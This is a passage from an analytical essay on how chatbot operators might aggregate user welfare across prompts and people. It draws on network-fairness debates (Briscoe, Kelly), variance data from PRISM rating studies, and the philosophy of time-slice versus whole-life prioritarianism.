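The logarithm is also the Atkinson transform at ε = 1, and network engineers use the rest of the family too. *Structural Properties of Proportional Fairness* (2007) gives the general version, with α in place of ε. It groups users into classes, multiplies the transformed rate of a user in each class by the number of users in that class, and adds the results. Proportional fairness is the case α = 1. As α grows without limit, the allocation approaches max-min fairness, which raises the lowest rates as far as possible.

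Much depends on whether a "user" in this formula is a person or a connection. Suppose two people share a link that carries 100 megabits a second, and one of them has nine connections open while the other has one. If the sum has one term per connection, and the first person gets x megabits in total, the network maximizes

9 ln(x/9) + ln(100 − x).

The maximum is at x = 90, where 9/x = 1/(100 − x), so the person with nine connections gets nine times as much capacity as the other. If the sum has one term per person, the network maximizes ln x + ln(100 − x), and each gets 50.

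Raising α does not help the person with one connection. For any α above 0, a sum over ten identical connections is largest when all ten have equal rates, so the split stays at 90 to 10 all the way to max-min fairness. In the chatbot example, a high enough ε favours the light users because their prompts start at a lower level. On the link, every connection gets the same 10 megabits, so there is no inequality between connections to correct, even though one person has nine times as much as the other.

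### Briscoe's critique

In *Flow Rate Fairness: Dismantling a Religion* (2007), the engineer Bob Briscoe attacks the practice of judging fairness between individual data transfers, which he calls flows. He argues that the problem is "far more basic than whether allocations should be max-min, proportional or whatever". In the terms used here, he thinks engineers were debating the curvature when they had the wrong unit.

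Briscoe writes that a flow is only a transfer of information between two applications, and that nobody has explained why transfers should have equal rights. He compares giving flows equal rates to calling food rations fair because all the boxes are the same size, regardless of how many boxes each person gets or how often. Under such a rule, anyone can gain by opening more flows than others or by keeping them running longer.

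He illustrates the second problem with a refugee camp that receives one loaf of bread at a time. Whoever is in the queue shares the loaf equally, but one person is in every queue while everyone else appears only once. If there are ten loaves and ten people in each queue, the regular gets a whole loaf in total and each of the others gets a tenth, so the result is very unequal even though every loaf was divided equally. A sum over prompts has the same flaw, since no term reflects how many other terms the same person has already contributed.

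People can also create extra flows. Briscoe describes three pairs of computers that relay parts of one another's traffic, so that their three flows become nine on a congested link. If n pairs cooperate and n is large, an ordinary pair competing for the same link would get about 1/n of what each cooperating pair gets.

Briscoe's alternative is to hold people accountable for the congestion they cause, rather than give each person an equal share. He measures this as a person's sending rate times the level of congestion, added up over time. If two people send 200 and 300 kilobits a second into a line that can carry 450, a tenth of the traffic is excess, so over half a second they are responsible for 10 and 15 kilobits of congestion. This approach, which Briscoe calls cost fairness, lets heavy users take more capacity if they cover the cost to others, but he insists that internet providers could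 keep flat monthly fees and limit the congestion each customer may cause.

He credits the idea to Kelly, whose 1997 version of proportional fairness gives each flow a weight. Someone who splits a flow into nine has to split its weight too, so each part gets a ninth. In the shared-link example, this restores the 50-50 split. Weighting each of a person's prompts by 1/nᵢ makes the same correction. Kelly's users could buy more total weight by paying for the congestion it caused, whereas dividing by nᵢ gives everyone the same total.

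Briscoe's argument therefore supports counting people rather than prompts, but it is less useful for deciding how much each person should count. He explicitly sets benefits aside. He says nobody expects a person who enjoys a hot shower to pay more than a neighbour who uses the same amount of electricity to make toast and enjoys it less. A welfare sum is meant to compare benefits, so it can't leave them out.

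### Replies to Briscoe

*Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic* (Floyd and Allman, 2008) is the fullest response considered here, although Floyd and Allman describe it as a separate viewpoint and not a rebuttal. They defend roughly equal rates between flows as an acceptable goal for ordinary internet traffic, without claiming it is the best one. This approach requires little of network equipment or of contracts between providers, had worked for about 20 years "however imperfectly", and gives everyone a reasonable chance of some capacity. Cost fairness would require changes to both equipment and contracts, and they expected it to be hard to introduce.

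They also dispute Briscoe's ethics. He appeals to the principle that people get what they pay for, and they answer that this isn't the consensus on how to share the internet. Many people would object to maximizing total utility measured by willingness to pay, because richer users could then crowd out poorer ones.

The two sides disagree about long-running use. Floyd and Allman consider one user who is online for ten hours a day and another who is online for ten minutes. They write that giving both the same rate while connected, for about the same price, "seems acceptable to us", even though the first user receives 60 times as much data. They judge the service by how well it serves people while they use it, which is closer to a person's average utility than to the total.

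They concede more on the number of connections, listing as an open question whether fairness should apply to each connection or take account of several between the same two computers. The web standard of the time recommended that a browser keep no more than two persistent connections to any server, and one edition of Windows XP allowed ten simultaneous peer-to-peer connections while another allowed five. Such limits restrict the size of the frequency multiplier but don't remove it, as with the cap on prompts per user in the dataset of Ouyang and colleagues.

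Other engineers replied on mailing lists. Antonov (2007), in *why fair sharing?*, agreed with much of the paper but objected to its focus on costs over benefits, since internet providers want to maximize profit and therefore care which customers are most profitable. A participant in *Does anyone have a defence in favour of flow ratefairness?* (2007) liked that cost fairness could accommodate different social policies in different places, and pointed out that technically skilled users could completely shut out naive ones during congestion. If so, the number of connections partly reflects know-how, which is a poor reason for giving someone more capacity.

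The size of the problem was also in dispute. In an exchange about a later draft, *A coment on "draft-briscoe-tsvwg-relax-fairness-00" re file-sharing*, Briscoe (2008) considered whether his figure of 500 to 5,000 times more traffic intensity for some users was ten times too high for most of the internet. He replied that even a factor of 5 to 50 would make equal flow rates the wrong goal. The break-even table gives that reasoning some support for prompts. At ε = 0.5, Update A wins once the heavy user sends a little over 40 times as many prompts as each light user, even though Update B would benefit ten people.

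Counting use per person is much easier with chatbots than on computer networks. Sergey Gorinsky, whom Wroclawski (2007) quotes in *why fair sharing?*, argued that fairness should apply to the humans behind the traffic, but thought this would require a very different network architecture. Briscoe explains that a router handles traffic from distant networks and can't identify which flows come from the same person, and that hundreds of accounts may share one internet address. A chatbot operator whose users sign in already has an account for each prompt. Accounts don't match people perfectly, but they are usually good enough for counting prompts per person, and some schedulers for AI systems already count use per client.

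## Variation within one user's sessions

In the examples so far, every prompt from the heavy user had the same utility. Real users get good answers to some prompts and poor answers to others. In a sum that applies a concave function to each prompt's utility, this variation lowers a user's contribution even when their average utility stays the same, and the reduction adds up over their prompts.

### The cost of an uneven record

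Suppose 45 of the heavy user's 90 prompts now have a utility of 100 and the other 45 have a utility of 36, for an average of 68. The ten light users still send one prompt each, with a utility of 16. If we sum the square root of each prompt's utility, the heavy user contributes 45 × 10 + 45 × 6 = 720. If all 90 prompts had a utility of 68, the heavy user would contribute 90 × √68, or about 742.2, so the variation lowers the contribution by about 22.2.

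The heavy user also contributed 720 in the original example, where every prompt was at 64. In this sum, a mixed record averaging 68 counts the same as a uniform record at 64.

Under a concave transform, the average of the transformed values is never higher than the transform of the average (Jensen's inequality). Going from 68 to 100 adds 1.75 to the square root, while going from 68 to 36 subtracts 2.25. Each pair of one good and one bad prompt therefore loses about half a unit, and the heavy user has 45 such pairs.

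A standard approximation shows what the loss depends on. Near a person's average ū, the transform is roughly

g(u) ≈ g(ū) + g′(ū)(u − ū) + ½ g″(ū)(u − ū)².

Here g′ is the slope and g″ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. When we add this up over a person's n prompts, the middle term disappears because the distances above and below the average cancel out. The last term is negative for a concave transform, which leaves

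loss ≈ n × ½ |g″(ū)| × s²,

where s² is the within-user variance, the average squared distance of a person's prompts from their own average. In the example every prompt is 32 points from the average, so s² is 1,024. The formula gives a loss of 20.5, a little below the true 22.2 because the scores are so far apart.

For the Atkinson family, the same loss is about εs²/(2ū) points of utility per prompt. At ε = 0.5, that is 3.8 points here, close to the exact value of 4. Doubling every prompt's distance from the average would roughly quadruple the loss.

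The loss depends as much on the number of prompts as on their spread. A user with one prompt at 100 and one at 36 loses 0.49, and the heavy user loses 45 times as much with the same mixture. The service may be just as erratic for a user with a single prompt, who loses nothing only because one prompt can't differ from its own average.

Unevenness also raises a person's total marginal weight. The heavy user's weight is 45/20 + 45/12 = 6, compared with 5.46 if every prompt were at 68. The heavy user therefore has 48 times the weight of one light user, instead of about 44 times.

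### Updates C and D

The developers again have two updates and can ship only one.

- Update C evens out the heavy user's prompts, so that all 90 have a utility of 68. The heavy user's total stays the same.
- Update D raises every light user's prompt from 16 to 36 and leaves the heavy user's record as it is.

| Rule | Gain from Update C | Gain from Update D |
|---|---|---|
| Raw per-prompt sum | 0 | 200 |
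| Concave per-prompt sum | 22.2 | 20 |
| Equal-person sum | 0 | 200 |
| Transformed-average sum | 0 | 20 |
| Transformed-total sum | 0 | 20 |

Of the five, only the concave per-prompt sum favours Update C. It is also the only one that transforms the utilities of individual prompts before combining them, so it alone depends on how one person's utility is spread over their sessions.

Update C helps 45 poor prompts, and someone who thinks evening out one person's experiences has moral value could count that in its favour. But the light users are at 16, well below even the heavy user's bad prompts, and Update D would only raise them to the level of those prompts. The concave per-prompt sum ranks Update C, which rearranges one person's sessions, above Update D, which benefits ten people who are worse off.

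Update C could make the heavy user worse off on average and still raise the sum. If it evened the prompts out at 67.7, the heavy user would lose 27 points in total, but the sum would rise by 20.5. The sum would rise if the prompts were evened out at any level above 64.

The usage count can reverse the decision, as it can with Updates A and B. Update C gains about 0.246 per prompt, so with the same half-and-half mixture it loses if the heavy user sends 80 prompts and wins if they send 82.

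Giving bad prompts more priority does not always help the light users either. At ε = 1, Update C gains 11.3 and Update D gains 8.1, so C's lead grows from 11% to 39%. Update C wins at any ε between about 0.42 and 2.17, so an operator who gradually raised ε from the raw sum would see the decision change twice. Below that range the transform hardly penalizes unevenness, and above it the light users' very low level outweighs everything else.

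### Splitting the variance

The total variance of the scores is the sum of two parts. The within-user part measures how far prompts' scores are from their sender's average, and the between-user part measures how far those averages are from the overall mean. The size of each part depends on whether we give equal weight to each prompt or to each person.

| | Within-user variance | Between-user variance | Within-user share |
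|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt counts equally | 921.6 | 243.4 | 79% |
| Each person counts equally | 93.1 | 223.5 | 29% |

Most of the variation is between one person's good and bad sessions when each prompt counts equally, but between the heavy user and everyone else when each person counts equally. The scores are the same in both rows, so a statement that "most variation in quality is within users" means little unless it specifies the weighting.

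The concave per-prompt sum follows the first row more closely. If all 100 prompts had the overall mean of 62.8, the sum of square roots would be 792.5. The actual sum is 760, so unevenness of every kind lowers the sum by 32.5. About two thirds of this apparent inequality penalty, 22.2, comes from variation within the heavy user's record rather than from inequality between people. The other 10.3 comes from the gap between the heavy user and the light users.

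### When only the worst prompt matters

As ε rises without limit, the sum approaches leximin applied to prompts. That rule protected the light users in the choice between Updates A and B only because all of the heavy user's prompts were better served than theirs.

If quality is instead random and everyone's prompts draw from the same distribution, each of the 100 prompts is equally likely to be the worst. The heavy user wrote 90 of them, so the worst prompt is theirs 90% of the time. Their weight in the raw sum comes from the same 90% share, so under these assumptions, giving absolute priority to the worst prompt again weights users by how much they use the system.

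Judging each person by their worst prompt still lets usage frequency distort the comparison. If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the expected worst of n prompts is 100/(n + 1). That is about 1 for a heavy user with 100 prompts and 50 for a light user with one, even though the system treats both the same way.

Looking at the worst prompts is still useful in practice. Heavy users are more likely to come across a rare failure, and fixing it may help everyone. That is a reason to search their logs for faults, but it doesn't make a heavy user the worst-off person.

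Very low scores can dominate the sum well before the limit. At ε = 2, raising a single prompt's score from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 to the sum, while all of Update D adds about 0.35.

### Repeated ratings of chatbots

How much this matters in practice depends on how much real users' experiences vary. Measuring that variation requires several ratings from each person, which the public dataset PRISM provides. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues) describes how 1,396 people talked with 21 language models in late 2023. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. Participants then continued with the model they had rated highest and rated two of its answers at each later turn.

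The researchers asked each PRISM participant for six conversations, and participants held 5.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. PRISM therefore has no heavy users in the sense used here, so it can't show whether heavy users' experiences vary more or less from session to session than other people's.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of the opening ratings. In the median conversation, the best and worst answers to the same prompt were 52 points apart. These answers came from different models, and scores were closer together when participants compared two answers from the same model, so a person who uses only one assistant would probably see less variation between possible answers to a prompt. But the 52-point figure leaves out all variation between prompts.

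A follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives a better estimate for whole conversations. It brought back 530 of the participants in September 2025. Each person talked to four models in each of four settings (a free choice of subject, their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing) and rated all 16 conversations from 0 to 100. After adjusting for the model, the setting and technical errors, the researchers estimated a variance of 144 between people and 476 within them. The between-person share (the intraclass correlation, or ICC) was 0.23, which leaves 77% within people. Because everyone had the same number of conversations to rate, weighting ratings equally gives nearly the same result as weighting people equally.

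The original PRISM data show a similar pattern. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) used a reward model to predict the ratings of 1,394 participants, then estimated how far each person's ratings generally fell above or below the predictions. These personal offsets had a variance of 115.7, roughly a fifth of the total variance in prediction errors, which was about 552 (a standard deviation of 23.5).

Between-person differences in these studies partly reflect how strictly people use the scale, so a low average doesn't necessarily mean bad service. The share of variance between people differed widely in two studies of other text from language models. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), 100 people each rated the quality of about 17 short clinical cases on a three-point scale, and about 8% of the remaining variance was between people. In *Personality as Relational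 Infrastructure* (2026), people rated messages from a language model with different personality traits. More than half of the variance was between people for most measures, including how effective a message seemed and whether it made people feel scared or sad. The exception was ratings of the model's empathy, which had an ICC of 0.23.

A search found no such split for everyday use of a deployed assistant. That split would be more useful than the figures from these studies, because the participants were paid and their usage counts were close to equal by design.

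### Comparison with mood

Psychologists have much more data on how people's experiences vary over time. In experience sampling, people report how they feel several times a day, usually on their phones, while in diary studies they report once a day. *Predictors of affect across social contexts* pools existing diary datasets, *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* includes momentary reports of mood on a scale from 0 to 100, and *Parent–adolescent interaction quality and adolescent affect* tracks adolescents' moods.

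| What people reported | Source | Between people | Within people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of a chatbot conversation | *PRISM-X* | 23% | 77% |
| Quality of a clinical case | *Generating Clinical Vignettes* | 8% | 92% |
| Most reactions to a message | *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* | 54–82% | 18–46% |
| Daily mood and loneliness | *Predictors of affect* | 51–65% | 35–49% |
| Momentary positive mood | *Affective Forecasting Accuracy* | 52% | 48% |
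| Momentary negative mood | *Affective Forecasting Accuracy* | 59% | 41% |
| Adolescents' positive mood | *Parent–adolescent interaction quality* | 60% | 40% |
| Adolescents' negative mood | *Parent–adolescent interaction quality* | 35% | 65% |

Variation in mood usually splits fairly evenly between and within people, while ratings of chatbot conversations vary mostly within people. This may be because a mood report describes a person, whose temperament stays much the same from moment to moment, and a conversation rating describes something the person has just seen. If per-prompt utility behaves like a conversation rating, most of the unevenness that a concave per-prompt sum penalizes will be within users. If it behaves more like mood, the within-user share will be closer to half, at least when people have similar usage counts.

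The measured variation is smaller than in the example with Updates C and D. Replacing the example's variance of 1,024 with the 476 from *PRISM-X* reduces the approximate gain from evening out the heavy user's record from 20.5 to 9.5. Update D would then score well above Update C, and the heavy user would have to send about 190 prompts before Update C scored higher. Someone who uses a chatbot all day could plausibly send that many, but the example does exaggerate how easily the problem arises.

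In *PRISM-X*, a technical error spoiled the model's first response in 3.2% of conversations and lowered the rating by about 56 points. If these errors struck at random, a person with one conversation would have a 3.2% chance of encountering one, and a person with 90 would have a 95% chance. A rule based only on worst prompts would therefore mostly identify people who had used the system enough to encounter an error.

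### Real variation and rating noise

Some within-user variation comes from rating errors rather than from the service. People misjudge an answer, slip with the slider or use the scale differently when they're tired. If these errors are zero on average, they tend to cancel out in a raw sum but not in a concave one, because an error downwards lowers a concave sum by more than an equal error upwards raises it. If the errors are unrelated to the true utilities, their variance is added to s² in the formula for the loss.

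The original heavy user's 90 prompts all have a true utility of 64. If errors put half the ratings at 80 and half at 48, the sum of square roots falls by 5.7. An operator who then removed the errors with a clearer rating form would record a gain of 5.7 without having improved a single answer.

Taking each person's average first removes most of the noise for heavy users, because the error variance of an average of n independent ratings is 1/n that of a single rating. A light user with only one rating gets no such reduction. The noise penalty in the transformed-average sum therefore falls mainly on light users, although pulling unreliable averages towards the overall mean can reduce it.

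Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues acknowledge that a numerical scale adds some measurement noise to each person's chatbot ratings. In *PRISM-X*, participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations at the end of each trial. The highest-rated conversation was also ranked first only 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. We can't convert this measure of consistency directly into a share of the variance.

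Only part of the variation is noise. Chen and colleagues explained about 26% of the variation between answers to the same prompt by which model wrote the answer, where the answer appeared on the screen, and simple features such as length. The remaining 74% includes noise and anything those features miss, such as whether the answer was correct.

Studies of mood and family life have gone further in separating real fluctuation from noise. They estimate reliability, the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences. For the adolescents, the reliability of changes within a person was 0.85 for positive mood and 0.64 for negative mood. So about 34% of the total variance in positive mood was real fluctuation within people, and 6% was noise. For negative mood, the figures were about 42% and 23%.

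A single question can be even less reliable. *Parenting stress spirals and a gendered labour division over the Christmas holidays* used one repeated question to measure how much a parent was planning and organizing for the family. Its reliability was 0.59 for changes within a person but 0.99 for differences between people, because averaging many reports removes nearly all the noise. A thumbs-up is also a single question, and if its within-user reliability were similar, about 40% of the within-user variance that a concave per-prompt sum penalizes would be noise.

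An operator could estimate the real within-user variance by asking some users to rate the same answers twice, some time apart. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the covariance between the ratings across one person's prompts estimates that variance. But people who remember their first rating may repeat it, which would make the ratings look more reliable than they are.

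## Whether priority belongs to the prompt or to the person

Of the views in moral philosophy, the concave per-prompt sum most closely resembles time-slice prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off a person is when they receive it. Whole-life prioritarianism instead gives priority to people whose lives go badly overall. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a whole-life one, because the numbers it transforms measure lifetime well-being.

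Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, gives a formula for each view. If wᵢₜ is person i's well-being at time t, and the well-being of a life is the sum over its times, the formulas are

time-slice: Σᵢ Σₜ g(wᵢₜ)

whole-life: Σᵢ g(Σₜ wᵢₜ).

If we replace times with prompts, the time-slice formula becomes the concave per-prompt sum and the whole-life formula becomes the transformed-total sum. The transformed-average sum also puts priority at the level of the person, and most of the arguments below apply equally to it.

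A longer life adds more terms to the time-slice formula, just as heavier use adds more terms to the per-prompt sum. But someone who lives to 90 has only three times as many years as someone who dies at 30, while the heavy user in the running example has 90 times as many prompts as a light user. Philosophers could tolerate this side effect for moments of life, but it may be much harder to accept for prompts.

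### The case for priority at a time

Much of the case comes from the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, whose examples Adler quotes. McKerlie suggests that a person might care more about relieving intense pain than about a larger reduction in milder pain at another time in their life. He also imagines immigrants who escaped deep poverty and now own shops in a poor neighbourhood. The shopkeepers may have had worse lives overall, but their neighbours are in poverty now, and McKerlie sees this as a reason to help the neighbours even if the same effort could help the shopkeepers more.

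Kappel's *Equality, Priority, and Time* (1997) discusses a case from Larry Temkin in which one man is healthy, rich and loved for forty years while another is ill and destitute. They then swap places for the next forty. Their lives are equally good overall, so someone who cares only about equality between whole lives has no complaint at any point. Kappel thinks such cases show that our concern is really for people who are badly off, and not for equality as such. But he concedes that one could keep a concern for whole lives and add a separate concern for relieving suffering. His only general objection to this combination is that it may be less economical.

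Parfit compared priority to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe because of how high they are, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. If priority likewise depends only on a person's absolute level, it isn't obvious why it should matter whether two levels belong to two people or to one person at two times. The political theorist Segall argues along these lines that priority applies within a life as well as between lives, although he thinks equality should concern only complete lives.

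Priority at a time is different from priority to the present, though the two are easily confused. As presented in *Priority and Time* (McKerlie 1997), priority at a time can justify saving resources to relieve one person's severe pain in the future rather than relieving someone else's milder pain now. It places all periods of all lives on one scale. The concave per-prompt sum works the same way, since a prompt at 16 has the same weight in January as in June.

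For chatbots, the view is most attractive when a single answer can do serious harm. If someone asks about a dangerous symptom and gets a useless reply, 89 good recipes don't obviously make up for it.

### Compensation within one person's record

Adler defends whole-life priority by appealing to the "separateness of persons". Someone who accepts a loss at one time for a gain at another both bears the loss and enjoys the gain. But when one person loses so that another can gain, nobody compensates the loser, which raises a question of fairness.

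A concave transform applied to each prompt doesn't distinguish between offsetting a person's loss with their own gain and offsetting it with someone else's. Suppose Keith has one prompt at 64 and another at 36, and Jarrell has a prompt at 36. Lowering Keith's better prompt from 64 to 49 takes 1 off the sum of square roots, and raising either of the other prompts from 36 to 49 adds 1. The sum therefore stays the same whether the 13-point gain goes to Keith or to Jarrell. If it goes to Keith, nobody benefits, because he loses 15 points to gain 13. If it goes to Jarrell, he is better off, and a prioritarian has to consider whether his gain justifies Keith's loss.

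Adler adds that the moment-by-moment view leaves out information that bears on fairness. If all of Keith's other prompts scored 10 and all of Jarrell's scored 90, the transfer would take from Keith, who gets worse service overall. The concave per-prompt sum would still show a tie, because prompts whose scores don't change drop out of the comparison.

The argument depends on people being able to see their past and future as their own. Adler considers a farmer with too little feed for two cows, Harry and Iris. Iris has gone hungry more often, but Adler doubts that Harry's better past is a reason to feed her first, because a cow can't recognize past meals as compensation for present hunger. People usually can, but Parfit pointed out that the psychological links between a child and the adult they become may be weak, which makes the adult's gains look less like compensation for the child. That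 worry has little force over a week of prompts, because a user's memories and aims barely change in that time.

A utilitarian may not be persuaded by this, since the raw per-prompt sum also treats transfers within a person the same as transfers between people. But the raw sum is at least correct in Keith's own case, where it falls by 2 when he loses 15 points to gain 13.

### A better result with a lower score

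Suppose a user needs two prompts to finish a task. A direct assistant answers each one immediately, with mediocre results. A questioning assistant starts by asking tedious questions, which makes its first response worse but its second much better.

| | First prompt | Second prompt | Total | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assistant | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Questioning assistant | 1 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 3.92 |

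The questioning assistant gives the user more in total but has the lower concave per-prompt sum. The sums would tie if its second prompt reached 9. Multiplying all four utilities by 10 doesn't change the ranking. With the Atkinson transform, the direct assistant ranks higher at any ε above about 0.41. If the user had 40 such tasks, the direct assistant would give them 60 fewer points in total. Update C also raises the sum by evening out one user's record.

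Andrić and Herlitz (2022), in *Prioritarianism, timeslices, and prudential value*, argue that all time-slice views violate Weak Pareto, the principle that an outcome is better if it is better for everyone. Someone who delays gratification gives up a benefit now for a larger one later. If they are worse off now than they will be later, a time-slice view can imply that the result is worse overall, even though it is better for that person and worse for nobody else.

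The problem also arises with more than one person. In one of Adler's examples, two people each have either 10 and then 20, or 13 in both periods. Both have better lives under the first pattern, with a total of 30 rather than 26, but a time-slice view that gives enough priority to worse-off time slices ranks the second pattern higher. With the Atkinson transform, this happens when ε is above about 2.5.

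Combining the two kinds of priority doesn't help. McKerlie describes a view that gives extra value to benefits at bad times, adds up the value in each life, and then gives priority to lives with little value. For prompts, this means transforming each utility, adding the results for each person, and transforming each total again. The second transform is increasing, so it keeps the order of 4 and 3.92, and the direct assistant still scores higher.

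In *Timeslice Prioritarianism, Prudence, and Weak Pareto*, Cato and Hirose (2024) discuss the objection and call prudence and Weak Pareto only "purportedly uncontroversial". A defender of time-slice priority could challenge either.

One can challenge the appeal to prudence by denying that 1 and 8.5 is better for the user. Moreno (2025), in *The (im)possibility of prudence*, argues that it is very hard to find a standard for comparing lives made up of better and worse stages, because this resembles comparing populations of different people. Perhaps very bad moments subtract more from a life than their scores reflect. Adler uses a similar idea to answer McKerlie's cases. If relieving severe pain does more for a person's well-being than an equal reduction in mild pain, whole-life priority can favor relieving the severe pain without counting moments separately.

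The concave per-prompt sum could satisfy Weak Pareto if the square root converted a quality score into the benefit the user actually gets, because the direct assistant would then be better for the user. But the transform would no longer express any moral priority, and an operator would have to choose ε by finding out how much users benefit. Adding any priority to this benefit measure would bring the conflict back, because two sums of this kind rank every one-person case alike only if their transforms are the same apart from the choice of zero and unit.

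One could challenge Weak Pareto itself by pointing out that whole-life prioritarians have trouble with a similar principle under risk. Suppose a person can have either an even chance of a lifetime total of 16 or 64, or 37 for certain. The gamble has a higher expected total (40) but a lower expected square root (6, compared with about 6.08). Adler accepts that every non-utilitarian ranking that respects certain basic principles of choice under risk has some conflict of this kind.

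That makes the objection less specific to time-slice priority, but the two conflicts are not equally bad. The person who takes the gamble may end up with 16, and concern for that result is a reason for caution. With the questioning assistant, the user is certain to get 9.5 instead of 8, and nobody else is affected. If the scores measure what users get from each prompt, Andrić and Herlitz's objection is a good reason not to transform each score separately.

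### Lives first or moments first

In *Weighing Lives* (2004), the economist and philosopher John Broome treats well-being as a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each time. One can evaluate each life and then combine the lives, or evaluate each moment and then combine the moments. With plain addition, the order makes no difference because both methods add the same cells.

The order of summing and transforming matters when the transform is concave. A prioritarian who starts with lives applies the transform to each person's total, while one who starts with moments applies it to each person's level at each moment, then sums the results across people and then across moments. Suppose two users each send one prompt a week for two weeks, and each week the operator can serve one of them at 64 and the other at 16.

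| | User 1 | User 2 | Lives first | Moments first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same user favoured both weeks | 64, 64 | 16, 16 | 16.97 | 24 |
| Users take turns | 64, 16 | 16, 64 | 17.89 | 24 |

Taking turns is better if priority depends on each user's total welfare over their life, since each user then gets 80 instead of one getting 128 and the other 32. The two arrangements are equally good if priority depends on welfare at each moment, because each week has one prompt at 64 and one at 16 either way. An operator who wants to avoid giving the same people the bad answers every week therefore has to base priority on each person's total.

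Broome rejects the route through moments, but his reason doesn't apply to chatbots. As Adler explains, Broome appeals to the value of long life, holding that it is better to divide a fixed amount of time at a given level of well-being among fewer, longer lives. Few people would say that a fixed number of equally good prompts should go to fewer, heavier users. Adler's argument from separateness doesn't rely on this idea and is more useful here.

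### What a person-level transform gives up

A 1968 theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman shows why nobody can keep every attractive feature of both routes. A group of variables is separable if variables outside the group never affect the ranking of options that differ only within it. One person's prompts are separable if an operator can compare two changes to that person's service without knowing how anyone else is doing.

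Gorman's theorem applies to a complete, transitive and continuous ranking in which each variable can take any value in an interval and always makes a difference. Suppose two groups overlap, neither contains the other, and both are separable. Then these groups are separable too:

- the variables that are in both groups
- the variables that are in either group
- the variables that are in one group but not the other, whether one takes each group's share alone or both shares together.

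Take the grid of two users and two weeks, and suppose that each user's prompts and each week's prompts are separable. User 1's prompts overlap with the first week's prompts in a single cell. Applying the theorem to this pair, and then to the other pairs of rows and columns, makes every group of cells separable. With at least three variables, that forces the ranking into a sum with one term per cell. If the ranking is also impartial between users and between weeks, every term uses the same function, and the result is

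Σᵢ Σₜ φ(uᵢₜ).

A linear φ gives the raw per-prompt sum, and a concave φ gives the concave one. Someone who accepts impartiality and both kinds of separability has no option besides these two sums. The theorem assumes a fixed set of prompts but doesn't need a full grid, because a user's whole record and a single day's traffic can overlap in the same way even if one person sends 90 prompts and another sends one.

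Applying a transform to each person's total or average keeps each user's prompts separable but not the weeks, so the ranking of this week's options can depend on last week's scores. Suppose two users each send one prompt a week, and the operator must choose between serving User 1 at 40 and User 2 at 20 this week, or User 1 at 20 and User 2 at 38. If both got 10 last week, the first option has the higher sum of square-rooted totals, about 12.5 to 12.4. If User 1 got 80 last week and User 2 got 10, the second option has the higher sum, about 16.9 to 16.4. Averages give the same rankings because both users send two prompts over the two weeks.

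This has a practical drawback, since the operator can't evaluate this week's service from this week's log alone, but it is easier to defend than giving up the separability of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Parfit's argument that research on the ancient Egyptians can't be relevant to whether we should have children now. It would be just as strange for a choice between two current users to depend on how well the system had served an unaffected third person. The service a user received earlier is relevant, though, because it affects whether that user has already had a fair share.

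### Is a prompt a slice of someone's well-being?

A prompt's utility measures only how well one service worked, although the comparison so far has treated a prompt as a moment of someone's life. McKerlie's version of time-slice priority considers the quality of the person's life during the period. Suppose a contented person gets a poor recipe, with a utility of 16, and a grieving person gets a fairly good draft of a funeral speech, with a utility of 64. The grieving person is worse off at that moment, but the concave per-prompt sum gives more weight to improving the recipe.

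McKerlie's "priority of needs" may be a closer match. It gives special value to meeting an urgent need, whatever the rest of the person's life is like. He imagines a choice between giving a painkiller to the person in the most pain and giving it to someone in less pain whose present life is worse overall. Priority at a time seems to favour the second person, while the priority of needs can favour the first. But a service score doesn't measure need either. A bad limerick and bad medical advice could both score 16, and the transform would give them equal priority. An operator who wants to protect people with urgent needs has to record how much is at stake in each prompt.

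Person-level rules have a version of the same weakness. A week's average service is weak evidence of how someone's life is going, so a transform of that average may give priority to a prosperous user who got two bad answers. Good answers can compensate the same person for bad ones, which is a reason to combine that person's prompts before applying any transform. But this doesn't show that poor service makes someone badly off in the sense that matters to prioritarians.

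Another difficulty, Adler argues, is that some goods don't exist at any single moment. Achieving something means adopting a goal, working towards it and reaching it, and the value of each step depends on the others. In a version of his example adapted to prompts, a user has three prompts and two possible projects, G and H. Finishing either project takes all three prompts, and a mixture of the two is worthless. No fixed scores for individual prompts can add up to the right answer, because starting with G would have to score higher than starting with H if the next two prompts are for G, but lower if they are for H.

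Many chatbot tasks have roughly this structure, such as fixing a program over a dozen exchanges of which only the last succeeds. Averaging a person's prompts doesn't solve the problem. Herlitz (2018), in *Against lifetime QALY prioritarianism*, makes a similar criticism of whole-life priority in health care. Adding up QALYs, which are years of life adjusted for quality, assumes that a state of health contributes the same amount to how well off someone is, whatever comes before or after it, and Herlitz finds that implausible. The equal-person sum makes the same assumption about prompts.

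Scoring whole tasks would help, because the questioning assistant would then get one score of 9.5 and the direct assistant one score of 8, and no increasing transform could reverse their order. But tasks are only parts of a person's record, like the "stages" of life that Adler considers as an alternative to moments. He objects that the boundaries between stages may be arbitrary, and that a stage-based view still treats a transfer between two stages of one life like a transfer between two people. Task boundaries may be arbitrary too, since a project someone returns to every week could count as one task or as fifty. And if each prompt in the eleven-person system is a complete task, scoring by task leaves the heavy user's weight unchanged.

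## When the number of prompts is not fixed

In the choice between Updates A and B, each person sends the same number of prompts under either update. In practice, that number depends on how people and software divide a task into prompts, and it can change when the service gets better or worse.

### One task, several prompts

Suppose a light user has one task, and the system's help with it is worth 64. If the user asks for everything in one prompt, the task adds √64 = 8 to the concave per-prompt sum. If the user splits it into four prompts worth 16 each, the task adds 4 × √16 = 16. The user gets the same help either way, but splitting the task doubles its contribution.

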